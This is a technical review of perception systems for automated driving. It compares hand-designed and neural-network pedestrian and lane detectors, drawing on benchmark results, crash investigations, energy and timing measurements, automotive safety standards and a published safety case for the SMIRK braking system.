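Zhang and colleagues also asked people to mark pedestrians in the test images, which were shown one at a time and in random order, so the markers could not see pedestrians move as a driver does. They missed 0.88% by the same measure. *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) reported 0.87% for LSFM after training it on additional datasets, and described this as the first time a detector had beaten the human baseline. The test set contains roughly a thousand people of the required size, so the difference of 0.01 percentage points is less than one person.

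Even the strictest setting allows one false alarm every 3.3 seconds at 30 images per second, which is generous for a vehicle. When Zhang and colleagues extended the range to one false alarm per 10,000 images, or one every five and a half minutes, the average miss rate for Checkerboards rose from 18.5% to 33.2%. The 2016 network paper reports a similar increase on the corrected labels, from 7.3% to 16.8%.

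The 50-pixel limit also excludes people whom a fast car would need to detect in order to stop in time. With the 740-pixel focal length used earlier, a person 1.7 metres tall fills 50 pixels at 25 metres. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² after half a second can stop within that distance from about 57 km/h, but from 100 km/h it needs 65 metres, and at that distance the same person is 19 pixels tall. In a wider test by Cao and colleagues, which includes everyone over 20 pixels tall and up to 80% hidden, the best network missed 38.2% and Checkerboards missed 68.7%.

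Such an average also counts all people equally, whether they are about to cross or standing behind a fence. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that the Caltech labels even include someone walking through an enclosed bridge above the street. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) argues that current measures prevent an evaluation that reflects the application, and proposes rules for sorting errors into categories before calculating a miss rate. A miss rate of 2% is good evidence that one detector is better than another, but it can't be converted into a collision rate.

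### Poles, leaves and half-hidden people

Zhang and colleagues examined all 402 false alarms and 148 misses that Checkerboards made when set to produce one false alarm per ten images. Many false alarms were second boxes around a person the detector had already found, but the most common were responses to the background, mainly to vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights.

Detectors that use HOG and its successors can mistake traffic lights and leaves for people because these features count edges in small cells. A standing person produces long, nearly vertical edges with a rounder shape on top, and so does a traffic light on a pole. Leaves produce edges in every direction, and some fit the template by chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest having the detector cover a taller area, since a pole continues upwards where a person ends.

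Hand-designed functions mostly missed small or partly hidden people, along with cyclists and people seen from the side. If a parked car hides someone's legs, a classifier that adds up evidence from the whole body gets the wrong evidence from every cell the car covers. It can't ignore those cells because it doesn't detect that the legs are hidden. Designers responded with separate classifiers for different kinds of occlusion, each of which needs its own training and threshold.

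Zhang and colleagues suspect that cyclists and people seen from the side are missed because most people in the training data walk along the pavement parallel to the car. A network trained on the same images would have the same gap. Small figures were missed because they contain few pixels, which is a difficulty for networks too. Zhang and colleagues had expected blur and low contrast to explain these misses, but found no correlation with either.

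Adding a neural network did not always improve detection. When Zhang and colleagues used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to re-score the boxes that Checkerboards proposed, the miss rate on corrected labels rose from 16.1% to 21.0%. Using the larger VGG network instead lowered it to 15.3%, and then correcting the position of the boxes lowered it to 11.1%. VGG rejected much more of the background but gave high scores to several overlapping boxes around the same person.

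### Lanes without clear paint

The lane benchmark CULane, which Pan and colleagues built from their Beijing recordings, divides its test images by difficulty. Their network achieved these F1 scores:

| Scene | Share of test images | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.7% | 90.6 |
| Crowded | 23.4% | 69.7 |
| Night | 20.3% | 66.1 |
| No visible line | 11.7% | 43.4 |
| Shadow | 2.7% | 66.9 |
| Dazzling light | 1.4% | 58.5 |
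| Curve | 1.2% | 64.4 |

On TuSimple, which consists mainly of motorway scenes in good light, the same network was 96.53% accurate. The two measures differ, but TuSimple clearly leaves out most of what makes lanes difficult to detect. Pan and colleagues compared their network only with other networks, so these figures don't show how many points a hand-designed detector would lose in each category. However, we can tell from the formulas of Aly's detector how it would go wrong.

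His program always keeps the highest 2.5% of the filter's results, which is 480 pixels of the bird's-eye picture. On an unmarked road, it therefore passes on the 480 pixels that look most like paint, such as those from tar seams, tyre tracks and curbs. A fixed minimum brightness would remove many of these, but it would also remove worn paint and, at night, paint beyond the reach of the headlights.

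**Shadows** produce a response that can be calculated from the filter's weights. A single edge between light and dark gives at most half the response of a painted stripe with the same difference in brightness. If sunlit tarmac is 100 grey levels brighter than the shadow of a crash barrier, the shadow's edge gives the same response as a stripe 50 levels brighter than the road. Worn paint that is only 30 levels brighter than the road gives a weaker response, so the program selects the shadow instead.

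An engineer can fix this by requiring the road on both sides of the stripe to be darker than the paint, which adds a threshold for how much darker. But the new rule rejects a line painted next to a pale concrete curb, because the curb is nearly as bright as the paint. An exception for lines at the edge of the road would solve that, but the program would first have to know where the road ends.

**Curves** break the step that adds up each column of the bird's-eye picture. On a motorway bend with a 1,000-metre radius, a lane line moves sideways by 20 centimetres over 20 metres, so most of it stays in a few columns. On a city bend with a 50-metre radius, it moves about 4 metres over the same distance, which is more than the width of a lane, and no column has a clear peak.

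This last failure comes from Aly's choice of rule, not from hand design in general. Where geometry describes the task well, a formula can cover cases that are missing from the data. Hofmann and colleagues' program tracks curvature, for example, so it can follow a tight bend without needing earlier examples. Curves are only 1.2% of the CULane test images, and if they are equally rare in the training images, the network had few examples to learn from.

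No adjustment to the filter helps when a line is hidden or has worn away completely. The network's score of 43.4 is its worst in the table, but it comes from images in which a stripe filter has little or nothing to measure.

### Every exception adds a rule

Adding exceptions was also the usual way to improve vehicle detectors. Dellaert and Thorpe's tracker relies on the rule that a car has strong edges where its four sides meet the background. This image processing is, in their words, "easily distracted by spurious features", so the program searches only near where it expects the car.

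The program must find the car before it can track it. It lists the three or five most likely positions for each of the car's four sides and tries every combination, which means 81 or 625 boxes instead of millions. If a lamp post, a shadow and a lane marking all have stronger edges than the left side of the car, the true position of that side may not be on the list, and no later step can recover it.

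Predicting the car's next position requires further assumptions. In one version, Dellaert and Thorpe assume that both vehicles keep a constant speed and rate of turn. They note that braking changes the speed, and that entering a bend or changing lanes changes the rate of turn. The program therefore adds uncertainty to each prediction, and someone has to choose how much. With too little, the program loses a braking car, and with too much, it can jump to a nearby distraction. Another version describes positions relative to the road, but assumes that the other car's lane is already known.

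Each of these choices is reasonable, and an engineer can read all of them, but they interact. Ten thresholds with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and the best value for bright sunshine may be wrong in rain. Training automates this search. It chose thousands of comparisons on ten hand-designed feature channels for the decision trees of 2014, and in neural networks it also chooses the features themselves. This makes networks flexible, but it also means that nobody can read the result as a list of rules.

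### Unfamiliar data, weather and deliberate patterns

A network's advantage shrinks when the test images come from a different source than the training images. Khan and colleagues trained several networks on the daytime scenes of Euro City Persons, a dataset from 31 European cities, and tested them on Caltech.

| Network | Missed after training on Caltech | Missed after training on Euro City Persons |
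|---|---|---|
| F2DNet | 2.2% | 16.9% |
| LSFM | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Pedestron | 6.2% | 8.1% |

The ranking of the three detectors reversed on unfamiliar data. F2DNet, the best on familiar data, missed more than twice as many people as Pedestron. Khan and colleagues conclude that LSFM generalises well to unseen data, but a fourfold increase in misses does not support this. In some cases, detection worsened most for distant people. On the European images, LSFM missed 9.9% of small figures after training on the same dataset and 42.1% after training only on CityPersons, whose images come from German cities.

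Some of the increase may reflect different labelling habits, since a detector can't predict that Caltech counts people on an enclosed bridge. Hand-designed features don't solve the problem either. Omran and colleagues found that such a detector missed 56% of the people in a Zurich dataset after training on a varied photo collection, and 76% after training on Caltech. The features were the same in both cases, so the trees trained on Caltech had adapted to one kind of street.

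Varied light and weather remain difficult even when the training images include them. On TJU-Traffic, a dataset with both, LSFM missed 18.7% of mostly visible people. Shastry (2024), in *Favoring One Among Equals Not a Good Idea*, lowered this to 17.4% with MTOM, which missed only 2.0% on Caltech. Huang and colleagues tested their 2025 network on Caltech and CityPersons, where it missed 7.7%, so their results don't cover snow, fog or night.

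Someone can also deliberately change an image to cause an error. Kaulen tested networks that had been trained to resist such changes. On small photographs, a change of at most 2 brightness levels, too small for a person to notice, still turned a correct answer into a wrong one for about 11% of the images.

Such changes to physical objects can also cause errors. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A network classified it as a different sign in 84.8% of the frames.

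A hand-designed detector is simpler to deceive than a network, because anyone who knows its rule can work out what will deceive it. A strip of white tape as wide as a lane line is enough to deceive Aly's filter. An engineer can predict this from the filter's formula, but has to search for stickers that deceive a network.

### The four fatal crashes

Bansal and colleagues conclude from four crashes that the most common fault is failing to detect that an obstacle exists. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated all four crashes, and its findings only partly support this conclusion.

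The March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this pattern least well. An Uber test car with LiDAR, radar and cameras hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The radar registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. At its speed of about 19 m/s, it could have stopped in about 35 metres. The system's classification of her changed several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. After each change, the program stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

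The system detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres away. Another rule then delayed braking for one second because the developers wanted to avoid hard braking after false alarms. The system had detected the pedestrian, though its unstable classification of her was a perception error. Engineers had written the rules that discarded her tracking history and delayed the braking. Those rules did as much harm as the wrong classifications, and a fully readable program can contain rules like them.

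The other three cars were Teslas using Autopilot, with cameras and radar but no LiDAR. In May 2016, one of them drove under a semi-trailer that was crossing a highway in Williston, Florida. The NTSB found that the system did not identify the truck and was not designed to identify crossing traffic. The cause was therefore a limit of the design. A detector made to recognise vehicles from behind can miss the side of a trailer whether it uses hand-designed rules or a neural network.

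A similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Tesla told investigators that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat. This suggests that the system detected the truck at least some of the time, but not consistently enough to make the car brake. Describing the truck as "not detected" hides this difference, which affects how engineers might fix the problem. If the system never detects a truck, it needs a better detector or another sensor, but if it detects the truck in some images, better tracking over time might also help.

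The March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, involved a lane-keeping error as well as an undetected obstacle. Autopilot first steered the car out of its lane into the area between the motorway and an exit, which the NTSB attributed to limitations in how the vision system processed the lane markings. This put the car in the path of a crash attenuator that its collision-avoidance systems were not designed to detect. With no vehicle ahead, the cruise control accelerated towards its set speed, and the car hit the attenuator.

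## How much computing and energy does each approach need?

The neural networks that surpassed hand-designed pedestrian detectors do far more arithmetic on each image, which takes time and energy. Engineers usually state the energy in joules per image or per pixel. A watt is one joule per second, so a detector that uses 1 joule per image and processes 30 images per second draws 30 watts.

### Two similar chips

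*Towards Closing the Energy Gap Between HOG and CNN Features* (Suleiman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared a chip that extracts HOG features with Eyeriss, a chip that runs convolutional networks. Both chips are built in 65-nanometre technology, with about a million logic gates and somewhat more than 150 kilobytes of memory each. Eyeriss ran the convolutional layers of two networks, AlexNet and the much larger VGG-16.

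| | HOG | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per second | 62.5 million | 1.8 million | 0.04 million |
| Power | 29.3 mW | 278 mW | 236 mW |
| Energy per pixel | 0.5 nJ | 155.5 nJ | 6,743 nJ |
| Operations per pixel | 700 | 25,800 | 610,300 |
| External memory traffic per pixel | 1 byte | 75 bytes | 2,129 bytes |

The HOG chip can process 30 full-HD images (1920 × 1080 pixels) per second. At the speeds in the table, Eyeriss would take more than a second to process one such image with AlexNet and nearly a minute with VGG-16.

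The first three layers of AlexNet matched HOG's accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Using all five layers nearly doubled the accuracy for 22% more energy, and VGG-16 was more accurate still. Suleiman and colleagues estimate that, at equal accuracy, the network uses about 100 times as much energy as HOG. However, they also report that all five layers use 311 times as much energy as HOG, and dividing that by 1.22 gives about 250 times for the first three.

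Most of the gap arises because AlexNet needs 37 times as many operations as HOG. Each operation also takes roughly ten times as much energy, which Suleiman and colleagues attribute mainly to programmability. The HOG gradient filter always has the weights −1, 0 and 1, so the HOG chip can subtract one pixel from another without multiplying. Eyeriss has to support filters of many sizes and load their weights as data. AlexNet's 2.3 million filter weights do not fit on the chip, so Eyeriss repeatedly fetches data from external memory, and moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. Building the weights into the circuit would not help, because a chip of this size has room for only about 10,000 fixed multipliers.

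Suleiman and colleagues expected that lower numerical precision, removing unneeded weights, compression and better-organised memory access could together cut energy use by a factor of ten. Their suggestion that this could close the gap is optimistic, because AlexNet would still use about 30 times as much energy as HOG.

Suleiman and Sze (2014), in *Energy-Efficient HOG-based Object Detection at 1080HD 60 fps with Multi-Scale Support*, simulated a complete hand-designed pedestrian detector from its finished circuit layout. It processed 60 full-HD images per second using only 45.3 milliwatts, or 0.36 nJ per pixel. The detector searches each image at 12 sizes to find people at different distances. Searching at only one size would lower the average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed detections and false alarms, from 0.39 to 0.17. The design also reduces each image to coarse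 brightness changes of 3 bits per pixel, which cut the power by 24% and lowered the score from 0.389 to 0.369.

These results are mainly of historical interest. Newer detectors miss far fewer people than HOG, and both networks and chips have improved a great deal since 2017.

### What newer hardware achieves

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes car processors with peak speeds from 5 to 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and power consumption from tens to hundreds of watts. According to the operation counts in the table, one full-HD camera at 30 images per second requires about 0.04 TOPS for HOG, 1.6 for AlexNet and 38 for VGG-16. The slowest of these processors could not run VGG-16 for one such camera, while the fastest could in theory run it for 26. Real programs reach only part of the peak speed.

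MLPerf Automotive is a public benchmark for comparing such processors, but it does not yet measure power. The closest figures here come from Nvidia's Jetson series, small computers for robots and roadside equipment. *Analytical and Convolutional Neural Network-Based Motion-Vector Propagation for Efficient Video Object Detection* (Abdul Majeed, Meribout and Joseph, 2026) reports results for the YOLOv11 detection network, run on a Jetson AGX Orin to find vehicles in traffic videos. The network received images of 960 × 960 pixels. The system processed 82 images per second at 22.9 watts, which is 0.279 joules per image, or about 300 nJ per pixel.

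That is less than a twentieth of what VGG-16 used on Eyeriss, but about 800 times the figure for the simulated HOG circuit. The comparison overstates the network's energy use, because the 0.279 joules also cover decoding the video, preparing the images and running the rest of the computer. Abdul Majeed and colleagues estimate that the network itself uses only a third of that energy, 0.092 joules.

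Lower numerical precision, one of the ways to save energy proposed in 2017, is now routine. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports that fruit detection on the smaller Jetson Orin Nano Super used 0.165–0.175 joules per image with 16-bit numbers and optimised software. With 32-bit numbers and standard software, it used almost three times as much energy. Using 8-bit numbers saved only another 12–14% and reduced accuracy considerably more than 16-bit numbers did.

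### Eight cameras in a car

Suppose a car has eight cameras that each record 30 images per second. Running YOLOv11 on all 240 images per second, at 0.279 joules per image, takes 67 watts. One Jetson AGX Orin handles 82 images per second, so the car would need three of them.

Abdul Majeed and colleagues reduced the energy per image with a hand-designed step. Video compression already records how small blocks of the picture move from one image to the next. Their program uses these movements to calculate how far each vehicle moved and how much its image grew, then adjusts the box around it. If the movements do not fit, the program runs the neural network again. The network processed only 48% of the images, but the share of vehicles missed rose from 9.0% to 12.9%. A vehicle that just entered the picture can stay undetected until the network runs again. All the test cameras were fixed beside the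 road, and the method may work less well on a moving car, where the whole picture shifts.

| Method | Energy per image | Eight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| HOG circuit of 2014 (simulated, full HD) | 0.00076 J | 0.18 W |
| YOLOv11 on every image | 0.279 J | 67 W |
| YOLOv11 with the hand-designed motion step | 0.177 J | 42 W |

Another version used a small trained network of 10,548 weights for the motion step. It used 0.319 joules per image, more than running YOLOv11 on every image, because the main processor needed about 9 milliseconds per image to prepare the motion data. The number of weights in a system is therefore a poor guide to its energy use.

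An electric car that uses 18 kWh per 100 km draws 18 kilowatts at 100 km/h. The detectors' 67 watts add 0.4% to that, which shortens a range of 400 km by about 1.5 km. In city traffic, at an average of 25 km/h and 15 kWh per 100 km, they add 1.8%. The HOG circuit's 0.18 watts would make no noticeable difference in either case, but few buyers would accept a worse pedestrian detector to gain 1.5 km of range.

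Suleiman and Sze note that heat dissipation limits the power of driver-assistance electronics. This limit is tighter than the one set by driving range. A processor drawing tens of watts is much harder to cool inside a small camera housing behind the windscreen than one drawing 45 milliwatts.

### The slowest case

A vehicle also needs each result by a deadline, and an average running time does not show that the program will always meet it. The worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a given processor, for any input and any state of the hardware. To calculate it, an engineer has to set an upper limit on both the number of steps the program can execute and the time each step can take, including delays caused by other programs using the same memory. Timing the program thousands of times gives only the longest time observed, which may be shorter than the worst case.

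Bansal and colleagues report that Depth Clustering, the LiDAR algorithm with the detection proof, processes 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on a single processor core of a Jetson Xavier. They cite *LiDAR Cluster First and Camera Inference Later* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which reports an average of 5.7 milliseconds for the 50.4° of the scan that the front camera covers. The 40-millisecond figure probably comes from scaling this up to 360°, which gives 41 milliseconds. If so, it is an average from clear-weather motorway driving, not an upper limit. At ten scans per second, the algorithm would keep the core busy about 40% of the time.

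Ground removal, the step covered by the proof, compares each point with the one below it, so the work hardly depends on the scene. The work in later steps can vary much more. For example, Chen and colleagues' method merges neighbouring groups of points by comparing groups in pairs, and repeats the process after any pass that merges some. If every pass merges just one pair, 20 groups require up to 1,330 comparisons and 200 groups up to 1.3 million, about a thousand times as many. An engineer can limit the number of groups, but must then decide how to handle obstacles beyond that limit.

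A convolutional network of fixed size performs the same number of multiplications for an empty road as for a crowded crossing. When Shojaei and colleagues ran two networks on real and computer-generated street images of the same size, the average times were almost identical. Chen and colleagues use this property to meet a time limit of 140 milliseconds. They measured in advance how long the YOLOv3 network takes to process different numbers and sizes of images. If a scene requires three images of 288 × 288 pixels, which would take 148 milliseconds, the program shrinks them to 256 × 256 pixels, which reduces the time to 115 milliseconds.

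The time per step still varies. In tests by Shojaei and colleagues, the detection network SSD took 73–78 milliseconds on average, but one image in 1,000 took longer than 102–107 milliseconds. At ten images per second, that is one slow image every 100 seconds. The tests ran on a shared server, so a car processor reserved for perception might vary less. Even so, a time limit that 99.9% of images meet is not a worst case, because the remaining 0.1% take longer.

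The motion step of Abdul Majeed and colleagues shows how a method can reduce the average processing time but make more images late. It lowered the mean time per image from 12.2 to 9.0 milliseconds, but the time within which the system finished 95% of images rose from 13.3 to 16.9 milliseconds. When the movements do not fit, the computer still has to run the network after calculating the motion, so these images take longer than with the network alone. At 60 images per second, a new image arrives every 16.7 milliseconds, so more than one image in 20 would be late, compared with fewer than one in 100 with the network alone.

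Timing is therefore predictable when a program does a fixed amount of work, whether or not it was trained. Aly's stripe filter and the HOG circuit also do the same calculations for every image, but a network that runs once per detected vehicle takes longer in heavy traffic. The timing of a simple program on its own processor core is easier to analyse than that of a network on a graphics processor that shares memory with other programs. The safety guarantee for Depth Clustering depends on such an analysis, because Bansal and colleagues assume that every result arrives on time and leave the proof to other research.

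### When the car already has a large processor

If a car needs a powerful processor anyway, for example to recognise pedestrians and traffic lights, the comparison depends on how much energy one more function adds. In the fruit-detection measurements, about half the energy per image went into keeping the computer switched on. *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (2026) describes a mostly hand-designed program that calculates a camera's own movement. The computer, a Jetson Orin Nano, used an average of 6.3 watts while running the program and 4.7 watts when idle. The program therefore adds only 1.6 watts if the computer is running anyway, but a dedicated computer for it would add all 6.3.

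A hand-designed function can also reduce the amount of computing a neural network needs. Chen and colleagues use Depth Clustering on LiDAR data to find the parts of the camera image that contain objects, and run YOLOv3 only on those. This took about 144 milliseconds per image, compared with 206 for the whole image at 608 × 608 pixels. But running YOLOv3 on the whole image at 512 × 512 took 148 milliseconds, with only slightly worse detection on most measures, so most of the time could be saved without LiDAR processing.

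Faster hardware and newer networks have reduced the benefit further. YOLOv3 took about 200 milliseconds per image on the Jetson Xavier in 2021, while YOLOv11 took 12 milliseconds on the Jetson AGX Orin in 2026 for images with two and a half times as many pixels.

Efficiency is still a good reason to use hand-designed algorithms in inexpensive driver-assistance systems. Shojaei and colleagues note that these systems tend to use smaller or classical models because larger ones run too slowly on their processors. Efficiency also matters for a safety monitor that must keep working on a small separate processor when the main computer fails. In the main perception system of a car with a 1,000-TOPS processor, saving a few watts is a weak reason to choose a hand-designed algorithm over a network that misses far fewer people.

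### Engineers and labels

Hand-designed functions save energy partly because people spend time simplifying them. In *Evolutionary Approximation of Gradient Orientation Module in HOG-based Human Detection System*, Wiglasz and Sekanina looked for a faster way to calculate the direction of a brightness change, one step of HOG. They had a computer generate and test candidate programs in 500 runs averaging 57 minutes each, about 20 days of processor time in total. Three of the resulting programs were faster and more accurate than the standard calculation. People still had to choose the step, define the permitted error and test the results in the complete detector.

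With networks, much of this effort goes into data and training. Training SSD once on 8-megapixel images took Shojaei and colleagues a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and they trained several versions. If each processor drew 700 watts, one training run used about 200 kWh. Divided among 100,000 cars, that is 2 watt-hours per car, which the eight-camera system above uses in less than two minutes.

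Labelled data is probably the larger cost. Pan and colleagues used 88,880 hand-labelled images to train their lane network. At one minute per image, labelling them would take one person about 1,480 hours, most of a working year. Shojaei and colleagues found no public dataset that met all their requirements, and many licences rule out commercial use. Because collecting real recordings is very expensive, they obtained computer-generated images for the two networks that process 8-megapixel pictures.

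Hand-designed functions still need labelled data. The classifier in the 2014 HOG detector has 4,608 trained weights, and even when a function has no trained parts, engineers need labelled recordings to measure how often it misses something. Hand design saves the most work when the camera changes, because a network may then need new recordings, labels and training before testing can begin.

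## What evidence do safety standards and regulators ask for?

A test measures how often a detector fails on a particular set of scenes. Before selling the vehicle, the manufacturer also has to argue that the remaining failures are acceptable. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, all from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describe how to build this argument. Carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow these documents, which are not laws. Governments have their own approval rules.

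### ISO 26262 and written code

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could cause harm, and whether the driver could prevent that harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

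Engineers then break each safety goal down into requirements, a software design and units of code, and record which requirement each unit fulfils. Suppose the goal is that a car travelling at 64 km/h must not hit a stationary obstacle 0.75 metres tall. The stopping calculation for the LiDAR algorithm Depth Clustering converts this goal into a detection distance of 21.1 metres, and the proof gives the beam spacing and angle threshold that achieve it. A reviewer can trace the goal through these steps to the line of code that compares the angle with the threshold.

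The standard also recommends measuring structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the instructions that ran at least once, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. At level D, ISO 26262 highly recommends tests that show every condition in a decision can change the result on its own. If a program brakes when an object is both close and approaching, this takes three tests: one where the object is close and approaching, one where it is only close, and one where it is only approaching.

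These measures provide almost no evidence about a neural network. The program that runs it consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and they are the same for every image. Processing a single photograph can therefore run every instruction and branch, whether or not the network detects pedestrians. A reviewer can check the loops, but can't judge the network's millions of weights by reading them.

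Test coverage can miss omissions in hand-written code too, because it measures only how much of the existing code has been tested. The software in Uber's test car had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and its developers could have tested every branch without discovering the missing rule.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked how much of the standard's first edition (2011) could apply to trained models. The software part of that edition lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. About 40% of these 34, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, do not apply to trained models at all. Others, such as tests with extreme input values, work unchanged, and some need adapting. ISO published a second edition in 2018, so the percentage is out of date, but their main objection, that the standard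 assumes a complete specification while a training set contains only examples, still holds.

They proposed that the standard could require conventional programming where engineers can specify a function completely. Under such a rule, a manufacturer might have had to use an algorithm like Depth Clustering to detect obstacles with LiDAR. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, they proposed that the standard should accept trained models and ask for partial specifications, for example that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall. They also recommended that it not encourage end-to-end systems, which have no stable units to check.

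### ISO 21448 and functions that work as designed

In the single-camera distance calculation, a 1° dip of the vehicle's nose makes a car 45 metres away appear 130 metres away. This happens even though the camera works, the code has no mistakes and every unit passes its tests. The hazard comes from the flat-road formula, which is not accurate enough when the vehicle brakes hard.

ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which it calls functional insufficiencies. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the standard applies wherever safety depends on sensors and processing algorithms to perceive the surroundings. This includes both hand-designed vision and neural networks. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver, but not deliberate attacks.

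The manufacturer looks for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For the camera formula, these include hard braking, bumps and hills. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the function or restricts where it may operate. The manufacturer then tests the known hazardous scenarios, searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely the remaining ones are.

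Analysis makes triggering conditions much easier to identify. The proof for Depth Clustering lists several, including fog, very low obstacles and ramps below the threshold angle, and an engineer can calculate where each begins to matter. With a neural network, the engineer has to find such conditions mainly by testing. Both approaches still require a search for unknown scenarios, because a proof covers only the conditions that someone thought to state.

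### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two older standards to trained components in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO can issue a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard. It already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

Its largest addition concerns data. It gives datasets a life cycle of requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance, much as ISO 26262 does for code. It also includes a safety analysis of how gaps or wrong labels in a dataset could lead to dangerous outputs. For example, if most people in the training images walk along the pavement, as Zhang and colleagues suspected of the Caltech recordings, the analysis should reveal that few are seen from the side.

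Other chapters cover deriving safety requirements for a trained model, virtual and physical tests, and the software tools used in training. After sale, the manufacturer must also collect data from the road, re-evaluate the safety argument at intervals and reapprove the model after retraining.

The document sets no maximum miss rate. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the applications differ so much and the technology changes so quickly. Instead, the manufacturer writes an assurance argument for its own project, using test results, analyses and other evidence to support the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Manufacturers can therefore use methods that the committee did not foresee, but an assessor has to decide how much evidence is enough, and two assessors may disagree.

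### The UN regulation and other approval rules

In most countries outside North America, a manufacturer needs type approval before selling a vehicle model. Type approval is a government's confirmation that the model meets the rules. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which do not cover driver-assistance systems. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted on the same requirements under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

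The regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them, or at least 13, have objected. Under the 1998 agreement, each country must turn the text into national law. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

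The rules require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). To show this, the manufacturer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Authorities also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must report on the system's performance after sale. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

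The European Union's existing type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles similarly combines performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

None of these rules appears to require an analysable algorithm. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at levels C and D, but does not highly recommend it at any level. ISO/PAS 8800 is open to any AI method. Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on automated driving, calls the UN approach "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). None of the published summaries mentions a restriction on the type of algorithm. A manufacturer can therefore use a detectability model as evidence, but may also rely on tests of a network that nobody can analyse. The required strength of those tests may depend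 on guidance that the UN working group was still drafting in mid-2026.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a neural network

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, but researchers have published one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the full argument, and the code and data are also public. The safety case follows ISO 21448, which was still a draft at the time, and AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence for a trained component.

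When the simulated radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from collision, SMIRK passes the camera image to a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million weights. If the network finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

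**Requirements.** The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it may brake for no reason, which the driver cannot counteract and which may cause a rear-end collision. The operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Under these conditions, the network must detect pedestrians with 93% accuracy up to 80 metres away and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it was achievable, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of collisions.

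The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures, which crossed the road or walked along it at various speeds, angles and distances. Another 100 scenarios contained spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The network trained on three of the figures and the cylinder. For the final test, engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the network used three other figures, the cube and the pyramid. Testing the network on figures it had trained on would have made it look better than it was.

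**The out-of-distribution check.** The second network is an autoencoder. It compresses the part of the image that contains the detected object to about 3% of its size and then tries to restore it. Since it has practised only on training images, it restores familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the restored image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and doesn't brake. The final test gave these results:

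| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, up to 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, up to 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images, up to 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, up to 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

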